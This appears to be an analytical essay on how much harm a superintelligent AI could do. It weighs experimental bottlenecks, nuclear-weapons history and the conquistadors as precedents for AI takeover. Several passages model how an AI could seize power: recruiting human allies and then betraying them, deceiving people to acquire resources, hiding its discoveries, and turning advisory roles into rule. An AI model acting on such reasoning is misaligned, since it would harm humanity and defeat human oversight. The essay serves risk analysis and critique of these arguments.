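*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) accepts that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and lists several limits that AI might meet sooner. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Improvement may stall because of flaws in the AI that began it. There is also only one star in the solar system, out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion to the others would be slow. The paper suggests that growth in ability might level off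 according to

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K,

where A is ability, f(A) is how fast it would grow if there were no limit, and K sets where it stops. Growth is fastest when f(A) reaches half of K, and it ends when f(A) equals K. This is a reasonable picture of how an intelligence explosion might run out of steam, but it is no help in working out whether that would happen just above human ability or a very long way above it. Nobody knows the value of K.

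The room for improvement also varies from task to task. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that no machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, and that forks may already be 95 per cent as good as forks can be. She guesses that there is a lot of room overall, though she does not think this is obvious. Small improvements can matter a great deal in conflict, because an AI that wanted to defeat humanity would only need to be better than its opponents.

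### Waiting for the experiment

Suppose a project takes ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, which is the minimum MIRI imagines for a superintelligence, would finish the thinking in about eight hours. It would still have to wait a year for the experiments, so the project would go only ten times faster.

Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the work that speeds up, and s is how much faster that share becomes, then

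overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

With s = 10,000, the overall speed-up is about 10 when p is 0.9 and about 99 when p is 0.99. Making the AI think even faster would hardly help, because the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p). To reach a speed-up of 5,000, p would have to be 0.9999, which allows less than an hour of waiting for each year of the original project.

MIRI concedes that experiments are a bottleneck, and makes the same point with the example of a car. One that went 100 times faster would not let anyone do their shopping 100 times faster, because there would still be traffic and time spent in the shop. But MIRI argues that a fast thinker would need fewer experiments, based on a comparison of two kinds of engineer. Software developers at Google test several designs a day because they can, while space probe designers have to plan carefully and run cheap simulations to avoid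 slow and expensive tests. Every test would be slow to a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than ours, and it could plan every project as carefully as engineers plan a space probe.

In terms of the formula, MIRI denies that the year of experiments is fixed. If better planning removed nine-tenths of the experiments, the ten-year project would take about five weeks instead of a year, and the overall speed-up would rise from 10 to about 99. The improvement would come from needing fewer experiments rather than from thinking faster about the same ones.

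The comparison with space probes supports MIRI's argument less than it appears to. Engineers can simulate a probe's journey because astronomers have spent centuries measuring how gravity moves objects in the solar system. A simulation of a completely new weapon would be reliable only where its designer already knew the relevant facts or had guessed them correctly. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had also done calculations, but they discovered their mistake about the fuel only when they detonated the bomb. A superintelligence would make fewer such mistakes, but it would have difficulty knowing in advance which of its assumptions were wrong.

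Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks that people should talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more of it helps. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), suggests asking of any task "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?", a passage that the economist Jones later put at the start of a paper on AI. Amodei names five things that hold intelligence back, which *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulator based on his essay, sets out for different fields:

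- experiments and other events in the world take time;
- some problems need data that nobody has yet;
- some systems are too complex to predict;
- people may resist a change, or may have to take part in it;
- physical laws cannot be broken.

Amodei finds it just as implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, and he expects AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. This tenfold speed-up matches what the formula gives for very fast thinkers when a tenth of the work cannot be sped up.

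Even this may be too cautious. Amodei attributes much of the progress in biology to a few broadly useful tools that let researchers measure or alter living things precisely and so get around their complexity. In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter asks why only biology should have such tools. If an AI could invent them for other fields, complexity or a lack of data might not hold it back for long.

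### A century in a decade

In a paper for Forethought, a research organisation, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar estimate for technology as a whole. They conclude that once AI systems could do as much research as all human researchers put together, the following decade would more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's model allows for two reasons why more research effort brings diminishing returns. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and they get in one another's way when many work at the same time. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600 times over, which means nearly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten million times over, even though developers can no longer scale up training and the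 AIs do not speed up their own improvement. To allow for slow experiments and equipment shortages, they then assume that the required growth is 10,000 times, which the conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand.

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that about ten times as much thinking can make up for slow experiments, but it is not clear that this works. If a tenth of a project can't be sped up, no amount of extra thinking will make the whole project go more than ten times faster. Their headline estimate of a century of progress in a decade requires only a tenfold speedup, so it could hold despite quite severe bottlenecks, although much faster progress might not be possible.

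They also give reasons to think that bottlenecks would be mild. An AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to design the most informative experiments. They add that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if particle physics and medicine made no progress.

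This last reason applies to estimates of general progress, but not to weapons. Someone building a particular weapon needs every step to work, and even great progress in mathematics cannot replace a missing material. The slowest necessary step therefore matters more than the average speed. MIRI's answer, that an AI would choose projects with short delays, works only if some weapon can be built without any very slow steps.

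People would have to respond to all this at their usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the last hundred years of technology arriving over the same period, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything in the twentieth century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours. Bottlenecks slow down defenders as well as attackers, and some of the defenders' delays come from people's need to sleep and hold meetings.

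### Being clever and being powerful

Grace disputes the claim, often used to introduce the danger of AI, that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is better off because he inherited other people's discoveries and lives in a huge society that coordinates its work. An AI with the intelligence of one human and no such society behind it would be more like Alice.

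The same applies to weapons. Building the first atomic bombs took the Manhattan Project about a hundred thousand people and several years, even though John von Neumann, a brilliant mathematician, worked on it. Grace therefore thinks it is a mistake to expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to make better weapons than a hundred thousand people could. She says this expectation is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

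This objection is strong against scenarios with a single slightly superhuman system, but weak against Karnofsky's, which involves several hundred million copies. They would outnumber the Manhattan Project's workforce several thousand times over, though they would need others to do physical work. Grace agrees that quantity matters. She thinks AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over the world, while systems only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not. She also guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating.

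Grace further doubts that intelligence reliably beats advantages such as money, allies and a reputation for honesty. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule over them. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a related argument from Swedish data, in which doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, so people with specialised AI tools could hold their own against a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks this conclusion is unlikely and offers another explanation for the data. If intelligence trades off at all against other useful qualities, such as charisma, chief executives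 may have more of those qualities.

All this evidence is limited because it compares people with other people. A person with an IQ of 130 lives among millions who are just as clever, and police and courts stop clever people from simply taking what they want. Grace anticipates part of this objection and replies that humans differ a lot in ability. She gives the example of chess, where about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale separate the best players from the worst.

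But in chess, where both sides start with equal forces, the Elo formula predicts that a player rated 2,000 points below the opponent will win about one game in 100,000. Intelligence matters less in ordinary life largely because people start with unequal resources. An heir of average ability, for example, can hire many people who are more intelligent. So Grace's evidence supports the view that resources can outweigh intelligence, but it doesn't show that they still would if the gap in intelligence were very large.

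The difference between intelligence and power is central to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider AI a "normal" technology like electricity or the Internet, one that could transform society but is not like a new species. In their view, humans owe their power to tools rather than to raw intelligence, and the idea of superintelligence becomes incoherent once one separates a system's capability from its power. People can therefore limit an AI's power without limiting its intelligence, by monitoring it, building in fail-safes and circuit breakers, and giving it no more access than its task requires.

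Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a system can be extremely intelligent and have very little power. Superintelligence is still a coherent idea, because a system could surpass people at every kind of cognitive work whether or not anyone gave it access to a factory.

MIRI replies that nobody will keep a superintelligence powerless. A system buried deep underground with no network connection might be safe but would be useless, and companies are building AI to change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to be gradual. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, quotes them on how slowly and uncertainly societies adopted earlier technologies. If AI follows the same pattern, people will have time to add safeguards as they hand over access. But past societies' slow adoption does not bind companies today, and one that expected to profit from giving an AI more control could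 decide to do so at any time.

### Which limits lower the ceiling?

A delay does not lower the ceiling on harm unless somebody uses the time against the agent. If the opposition stays the same, more time cannot reduce the greatest harm an agent could do, because an agent with two years could always do what it would have done with one. Slow experiments and missing data therefore do not lower the ceiling for an agent that can wait. The same is true of some of Amodei's human constraints, if people are merely slow to agree.

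In a contest, however, a delay can decide who wins. Suppose that people would need three months to discover a dangerous project and shut it down. If a tenth of a ten-year project can't be hurried, an AI would need a year, and people would stop it nine months before it finished. If only a hundredth can't be hurried, the AI would finish in about five weeks. The dispute between MIRI and its critics over how many experiments a superintelligence would need is therefore partly a dispute about how much harm an AI could do, at least when people are trying to stop it.

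Physical laws permanently limit the harm an AI could do, but mostly at levels too high to protect anyone on Earth. Chaos permanently rules out schemes that rely on exact long-range predictions, but not cruder ones. A lack of resources limits the harm only while it lasts. An AI without laboratories or power stations might acquire them by earning money or deceiving people, or their owners might hand over control because they decided the AI would run them better.

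## What the history of nuclear weapons shows

The builders of the first nuclear weapons were extremely well supplied by the standards of the 1940s, because they had the support of the world's richest economy. People who use the bomb to argue for a high ceiling on AI harm tend to stress how little its builders had to work with, which is true by cosmic standards but not by those of the time.

### What the first bombs cost

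The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in December 1938. The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in New Mexico just over six and a half years later, on 16 July 1945. Most of the work took place in the last three of those years. In late 1942 the bomb was still little more than an idea. The historian Alex Wellerstein reports in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) that by June 1944 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, had 125,310 workers.

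Many more people than that worked on the bomb at some point, because few stayed long. At Hanford, one of the two main production sites, a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month. Wellerstein estimates that the project had employed about half a million people by the end of the war, or one in every 250 Americans. The estimate may count some people twice, since the records list hires rather than individuals.

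By the end of 1945 the project had cost $1.89 billion, which is very roughly $28 billion to $37 billion in 2025 money, depending on how one adjusts for inflation. The country could easily afford it. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 prices, compared with $31.5 billion for all bombs, mines and grenades and $64 billion for tanks. The money went to the following places:

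| Site or purpose | Cost to the end of 1945 (millions of dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly enriching uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (producing plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (designing the bombs) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants (a back-up) | 27 | 1% |

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) shows that some 80 per cent of the project's money paid for plants to produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. Los Alamos, the laboratory where the famous physicists worked, received 4 per cent and employed a couple of thousand people at most. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, told Congress in 1945 that scientists had been necessary, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic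 bomb".

Wellerstein explains Germany's failure to build a bomb in the same way. German physicists made mistakes and were behind on several points, but their understanding was not too far from what they needed. They never came close to turning it into an industrial programme. Even in the United States, the supply of fissile material determined when the bombings of Japan took place, according to *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (Wellerstein, 2025).

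The atomic bomb is a poor example of what intelligence can do with few resources. An AI that knew how to build one but controlled no industry would be in a worse position than wartime Germany, because Germany had factories.

### Three physicists and a library

In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked young physicists to design a nuclear weapon for an imaginary "Nth country", meaning whichever country might get the bomb next. The laboratory wanted to find out how hard the design work was on its own. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, has released the surviving records of this Nth Country Experiment, with most of the technical content blacked out.

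David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers but could read only published material. They had to communicate with their supervising committee in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint.

Livermore expected the work to take a year. It took almost three because the physicists worked part-time, putting in about three person-years in total. Dobson and Selden did not learn whether their design would have worked until after their final briefing at the laboratory. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the project report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Dobson said the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. Livermore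 concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible nuclear weapon.

The experiment suggests that by the 1960s a few people could do the part of the Manhattan Project that had needed a laboratory full of outstanding physicists. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, and noted that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew that a bomb could work and had twenty years of published research to draw on.

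The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a bomb with the help of a library, but nobody built it. *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) argues that designing a bomb on paper is a small step compared with producing the material, making the parts and assembling them without getting killed. Livermore's own cost estimate supports this. It identified producing the plutonium as "the major expense", at about $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them, with a staff of several hundred. That is far less than the Manhattan Project spent, but far more than the design work required.

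The experiment also provides some evidence on MIRI's claim that better thinkers would need fewer tests. Dobson and Selden believed their design was credible without a test explosion, though other people had already tested weapons of that kind. They saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, which is far more powerful, without testing. A superintelligence might have needed less testing than they thought necessary, but the experiment cannot show how much less.

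### Seven thousand years of progress at once

Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump because they draw on a different source of energy. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the electrons of atoms, while fission releases it by splitting the nucleus. Splitting one uranium nucleus releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, and a kilogram of uranium contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei. If every nucleus split, the energy released would be

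(2.6 × 10²⁴) × (3.2 × 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 8 × 10¹³ joules.

A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 × 10⁶ joules. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium releases about 20 million times as much energy, equivalent to roughly 20,000 tonnes of TNT.

Real bombs fell far short of this, because most of their weight was not fissile material and much of the fissile material did not split. Even so, they were a huge improvement on earlier explosives. According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT by 1940. The best was 4,500 times as effective by 1945 and 5 million times as effective by 1960.

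AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures this jump against the earlier trend, which began with gunpowder. If progress had been exponential, the Nagasaki bomb arrived about seven thousand years early. This implies that explosive power per kilogram had been doubling only about every 600 years. A forecaster in 1940 who trusted the trend would have expected to wait about 1,500 years for an explosive ten times as strong as TNT. If progress had been linear instead, the bomb still arrived over three thousand years early.

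This is the best evidence the nuclear case offers for a high ceiling, because it shows that a long record of slow, steady progress does not limit what comes next. Someone who argues that no weapon can be much worse than today's because weapons have usually improved slowly is making the same mistake as the 1940 forecaster.

But energy per kilogram cannot make a jump this large again. By Einstein's equation E = mc², the most energy anyone could extract from a kilogram of matter is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, only about 1,100 times as much as complete fission releases. Antimatter could in principle release that much, but nobody has a useful quantity of it. A future weapon, such as a disease, could do more harm without releasing more energy, so this limit applies to bombs rather than to harm in general.

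The jump also looks less impressive when measured in money. AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,400 per ton in 2014 prices. The same explosive energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 without counting the factories, and $111,000 with their cost spread over the first nine bombs. The $16,800 figure is based on an anecdote. Just before the plane took off for Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot whether he knew what the bomb had cost, and the pilot answered "About $25 million". The data are weak, but they give no sign that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper than TNT for the same explosive energy.

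Nuclear weapons were expensive at first and became cheap later. Nielsen calculates that a modern American thermonuclear bomb costs about $8,000 per kiloton, excluding operating costs. That is $8 for the equivalent of a ton of TNT, less than a thousandth of the price of the TNT itself. The first bombs were also few. By the summer of 1946 the United States had built nine and had exploded five of them in tests and in the war. The remaining four could not have devastated the whole world. The discovery of fission made arsenals large enough to do that possible, but building them took many more years of industrial production.

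AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that explosives improved very slowly until the United States spent roughly 1 per cent of a year's GDP on the problem, and then improved very fast. If this jump came from physics, it seems odd that the spending came at the same time. Perhaps physicists could see the jump coming, and nobody would spend small sums every year on something that obviously needed a vast one. If so, the physicists' knowledge helped partly because it let them persuade a government to supply the resources. An AI might do the same, though it would have to reveal what it had found or lie convincingly about it.

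The jump in explosive power is easy to confuse with another nuclear jump that people use as an analogy for AI. Grace explains that when Yudkowsky compares AI progress with nuclear physics, he means a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor that goes from almost inert to extremely reactive when someone adds a little more material. That comparison is about how suddenly an AI might improve, and it provides no evidence about how destructive the weapons an AI invented could be.

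### Would the sky catch fire?

The physicists who built the bomb also had to work out the greatest harm it could do. Some worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air react with one another, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction across the whole atmosphere. According to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Emil Konopinski calculated that this would not happen, and further work by Hans Bethe and Edward Teller seemed to confirm his result before the first test. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a 1946 report.

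Their method was to compare two rates. Hot air gains energy from nuclear reactions and loses it by radiation. They defined a safety factor,

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained,

so that a reaction would die out whenever the factor was above 1. They deliberately made what they called "rather extravagant assumptions" about how readily nitrogen reacts, which should have made the danger look greater than it was. The factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature, although it fell to about 1.6 at its lowest.

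A margin of 1.6 is uncomfortably thin when every life on Earth is at stake, but there were further reasons for confidence. According to a passage of the report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs much larger than those the project was considering could heat air to such temperatures, and even then another physical effect would carry energy away. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and its experimental basis was unsatisfactory. Later tests, including a Soviet bomb of about 50 megatons, did not ignite the atmosphere.

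The Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 had two and a half times the predicted yield because its designers had made a mistake about the fuel. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers were experts on exactly this kind of weapon, and they had much better data and computers than anyone had during the Second World War.

Bravo's error of two and a half times was larger than the ignition calculation's safety factor of 1.6, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the calculations had different aims. Bravo's designers wanted the most accurate prediction of the yield, so an error in either direction was always likely. The ignition calculation only had to show that losses would exceed gains, and it used pessimistic assumptions where the data were poor, so it could have been badly wrong about the details and still have reached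 the right conclusion. Pessimistic assumptions don't protect against every mistake, however. Bravo's designers left out a reaction that mattered, and a similar omission could have invalidated the ignition calculation too.

Two cases cannot tell us how often experts get such calculations wrong. If we start by treating every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then after one correct calculation and one mistaken one, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is between about 9 and 91 per cent. Even this overstates what we know, because these are two of the most famous calculations in the history of nuclear weapons rather than a random pair.

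Survival also biases the record. If the ignition calculation had wrongly shown the test to be safe, nobody would be alive to record the error. Every surviving civilisation will therefore find that its experts, however careless, have been right every time they said an experiment would not kill everyone.

The ignition calculation shows that people can sometimes rule out a route to disaster without knowing who might attempt it. If the calculation is correct, even a superintelligence could not set the air alight with those bombs, because intelligence does not change how fast hot air loses energy. Arguments of this kind lower the ceiling on possible harm. But this one covers a single route, and the physicists could check it only because somebody had already thought of the danger.

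### Better designs and scarce materials

The Manhattan Project's financial accounts let us estimate how much help better thinking would have been. If an AI had supplied everything from Los Alamos and the other research laboratories for free, the project's cost would have fallen by less than 8 per cent. The saving is limited by the laboratories' share of the total cost, just as speeding up one part of a project can save no more than the time that part takes.

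That estimate is too low, because a good thinker could also have improved the production. Oak Ridge had plants for enriching uranium by three methods, which together accounted for over half of the project's cost. Hanford produced the plutonium for the Trinity and Nagasaki bombs. Someone who had known from the start that Hanford would succeed could have skipped the uranium plants and saved that money, but would still have needed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of construction.

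Better design can also produce more weapons from the same scarce material. After the Trinity test, Oppenheimer suggested using the uranium meant for the Hiroshima bomb in several bombs of a more economical design. Wellerstein explains in a reply to a reader that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because the change would have taken time and he wanted the bomb ready as soon as possible.

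The Soviet bomb project offers a rough test of whether knowledge was the main obstacle. Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work, and spies had given them information from Los Alamos. Yet Wellerstein has seen estimates that the project used about 600,000 people, at least as many as the American one. The comparison is imperfect because the estimates may not count the same kinds of worker, and the Soviet economy was poorer and had been badly damaged by the war. Still, if knowledge had been the main obstacle, the Soviet project would probably have been much smaller.

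An AI short of materials would face the same difficulty, and earning money online might not solve it. A reader of Wellerstein's article remarks that in 1941 all the central banks in the world could not have bought a gram of plutonium, because nobody had one to sell. Governments now have fissile material, but they guard it, and the National Security Archive still considers access to it the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. An AI could try to take over existing weapons or persuade a government to build more, but its success would depend on how well it dealt with people, and a better bomb design would hardly help.

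A lack of materials would limit an AI much less if some route to great harm needed few of them. Bostrom's "easy nukes" would be one such route, and we are safe from them only because physics apparently does not allow them. *AI and Cheap Weapons* distinguishes weapons that are hard to make mostly because they require expertise from nuclear weapons, which would still require enrichment and large-scale manufacturing even if the expertise were freely available. An AI would add much more to the danger from the first kind. The extreme case would be something that made copies of itself from whatever was around it, because people might then need to manufacture only a tiny first batch.

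## Conquest, human evolution and other historical comparisons

In the early sixteenth century, a few Spanish and Portuguese commanders with very small forces took control of resources far greater than their own. Their conquests are the usual historical evidence that a modest gap in ability can become a huge gap in power.

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors as a group that came to dominate others through fairly small advantages in technology and planning, without any difference in brain size.

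### Five hundred men in Mexico

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives the fullest version of the argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), which describes three conquests within about thirty years.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million inhabitants, over 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. A revolt drove him out of Tenochtitlán in 1520, but he returned the following May with a much larger army and took the city.

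Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even bigger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war and agreed to meet him. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, Atahualpa had about 40,000 men nearby and felt he had little to fear. Pizarro ambushed him, collected an enormous ransom and then had him killed. The Spanish ruled through puppet emperors while they put down rebellions, and had complete control by 1572.

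Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, helped draw up a plan in 1506 to seize the main ports around the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade. He had completed the plan by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannons than he had.

Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue that an AI starting out in a laboratory would not have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which a conqueror persuades some people to obey, uses them to win a battle, and gains more followers by winning. If Mexico had five million inhabitants, Cortés began with one soldier for every 10,000 of them. For today's eight billion people, the same ratio would give 800,000 AIs, far fewer than the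 several hundred million copies in Karnofsky's scenario.

### What won the wars

Kokotajlo himself attributes the conquest to technology combined with strategic and diplomatic cunning. He doubts that technology alone would have been enough. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it, and left, Kokotajlo thinks they probably wouldn't have conquered the country, even though they would have known it far better than Cortés did. Spanish equipment also wasn't always much better. Many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

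Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' cunning to experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been capturing ports around Africa for more than a century. This makes the comparison with AI less direct, because nobody thinks the conquistadors were more intelligent than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the same benefits as experience. It might, and an AI could also read about every recorded conquest. But the people it was trying to conquer could read about them too, whereas Atahualpa had no way of reading about Cortés.

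Kokotajlo's readers objected most forcefully about the role of disease. In response, he added a caveat that such conquests might happen only "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three history books. In replies to readers, he pointed out that smallpox reached Tenochtitlán only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and fled the city, and that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies.

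Textbooks give disease more weight. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the epidemic in Tenochtitlán as much importance in the city's fall as military resources and strategy, and Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources* suggests germs may have been the Europeans' greatest advantage. Kokotajlo's point about timing explains how Cortés first got into the city, but the epidemic came before the siege that decided the war. In Peru, an epidemic was already under way when Pizarro arrived.

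Kokotajlo relies on Afonso's case because Afonso had no epidemic to help him. But Afonso captured ports, not an empire, and he may have faced less resistance at sea than the size of his enemies suggests. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period. According to the publisher's summary at the London Review Bookshop, Sharman thinks they gained control of the seas largely by default, because the great land powers cared little about war and trade there. Afonso's case suggests that an AI might similarly gain power where people weren't paying attention, but it is weaker evidence that an AI could take what people were determined to keep.

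Local allies made an even bigger difference in Mexico. Cortés attacked Tenochtitlán in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of his army. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. The two armies were therefore broadly similar in size, and both were overwhelmingly Mexican. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk adds that the Spanish then left most local rulers in place and took over the existing tribute system.

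The comparison still has some use. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which one human faction has AI advisers, wins, and finds that the advisers have become its rulers. The Spanish similarly broke their treaties with their Mexican allies. But an AI that depended on human allies would have to keep them alive and willing to help until it could manage without them. Alliances could give it control of a country long before it was able to kill everyone there.

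### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies choosing his cases to suit his argument. He argues that three spectacular conquests by people from one small region, within a few decades, would be a strange coincidence. He also knew only about Cortés and Pizarro when he began, predicted that he would find a similar story elsewhere, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. This slightly supports him, but he was looking for another success, and that kind of search does not turn up failures.

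When someone at his talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. A textbook from Macmillan lists four failed expeditions: those of Juan Ponce de León, whom the Calusa killed in Florida in 1521; Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, whose settlement of 1526 fell to sickness and hostile inhabitants; Pánfilo de Narváez, whose expedition ended in a shipwreck in 1528; and Hernando de Soto, who went looking for another Peru. *The Western Invasion* describes another expedition to Florida in the late 1550s that a hurricane wrecked, and three more failures between 1560 and 1563, after which the king of Spain gave up trying to settle there.

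That makes eight failures in and around Florida alone, compared with two great conquests in the whole of the Americas. These ten cases are too incomplete to give a success rate, because they leave out the dozens of lesser conquests Kokotajlo mentions and the many failures historians have neglected. MacDonald and Waters, who published a book on failed colonies in 2020, note that most such colonies get only occasional and often cryptic references. Kokotajlo also has a fair reply, which is that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas and both fell. Florida had no comparable empire for an invader to take over.

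Europeans fared worse outside the Americas. According to Times Higher Education's review of *Empires of the Weak*, European states lost more often than they won against the Ottoman Empire in North Africa and Eastern Europe, the only places where they sent large professional armies against a non-European enemy.

One success is enough to show that a tiny force can conquer an empire. To judge what such a force could do fairly reliably, we also need to know how often people in the same position failed. Cortés himself nearly lost everything several times.

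### Humans and chimpanzees

The comparison between humans and other apes involves a much larger gap in ability. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* quotes Bostrom's observation that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Gorillas are stronger, but humans are cleverer. Bostrom argues that if machines became cleverer than humans, our fate might come to depend on them in the same way.

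Some people add that human brains are not very different from those of other apes. If such a small difference took us from stone tools to spacecraft, a machine only slightly beyond the human level might be far more powerful than we are. Grace replies that the differences may include abilities that help us communicate, and an AI trained on human language would not be the first to have those. Even if a single improvement made humans much more capable, AI developers might find it well before or well after their machines reached the human level.

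Intelligence doesn't always bring this kind of control, either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff also quotes, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Whatever gave humans this kind of control may not have been a general increase in intelligence.

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their power to knowledge that accumulates over generations, rather than to how clever each person is. Grace makes the same point by comparing a Stone Age genius with an ordinary modern American. The timing supports this view, since human brains have changed little in the last ten thousand years while human power has grown enormously.

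If Henrich is right, the gap between humans and chimpanzees exists mainly because humans build up knowledge and chimpanzees hardly do. An AI's human opponents would already build up knowledge, and they could learn from whatever the AI published or sold, whereas chimpanzees can't copy human inventions by reading about them. An AI that was merely cleverer than any one person would therefore have a far smaller advantage over humanity than humanity has over chimpanzees.

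The best reply accepts Henrich's account and applies it to machines. Yudkowsky and Soares note that digital minds could copy themselves and trade experiences. A surgeon trains for many years, and most of what she has learned dies with her. A copy of an AI would start with everything the original had learned, and if one copy discovered something useful, the others could have it almost at once. A population of AIs might accumulate knowledge much faster than people do, for the same reason that people accumulate it much faster than chimpanzees.

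An AI would still have to catch up with people in some ways. Grace points out that people inherit a lot of unwritten information by copying one another's habits and using things that others made. A factory owner, for example, benefits from the engineers' design without knowing what they knew. AIs could learn some of this by working alongside people, but people would decide how much access to give them. Grace also expects AIs' work to be sold, with the proceeds going to their owners and the discoveries going to society. Society's shared knowledge would then grow, and AIs would gain a decisive advantage only if they kept important discoveries to themselves.

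Corporations provide a useful check on all these arguments. They pursue goals, pool the knowledge of thousands of people and can do things no individual could. Grace rewrites the standard case for AI catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI" and finds that most of it still seems to apply, although few people expect corporations to end the human race. One obvious difference is that corporations are made of people, who need air and food and can refuse to cooperate. But anyone who relies on that difference has to include it in the argument rather than appeal to superior ability alone.

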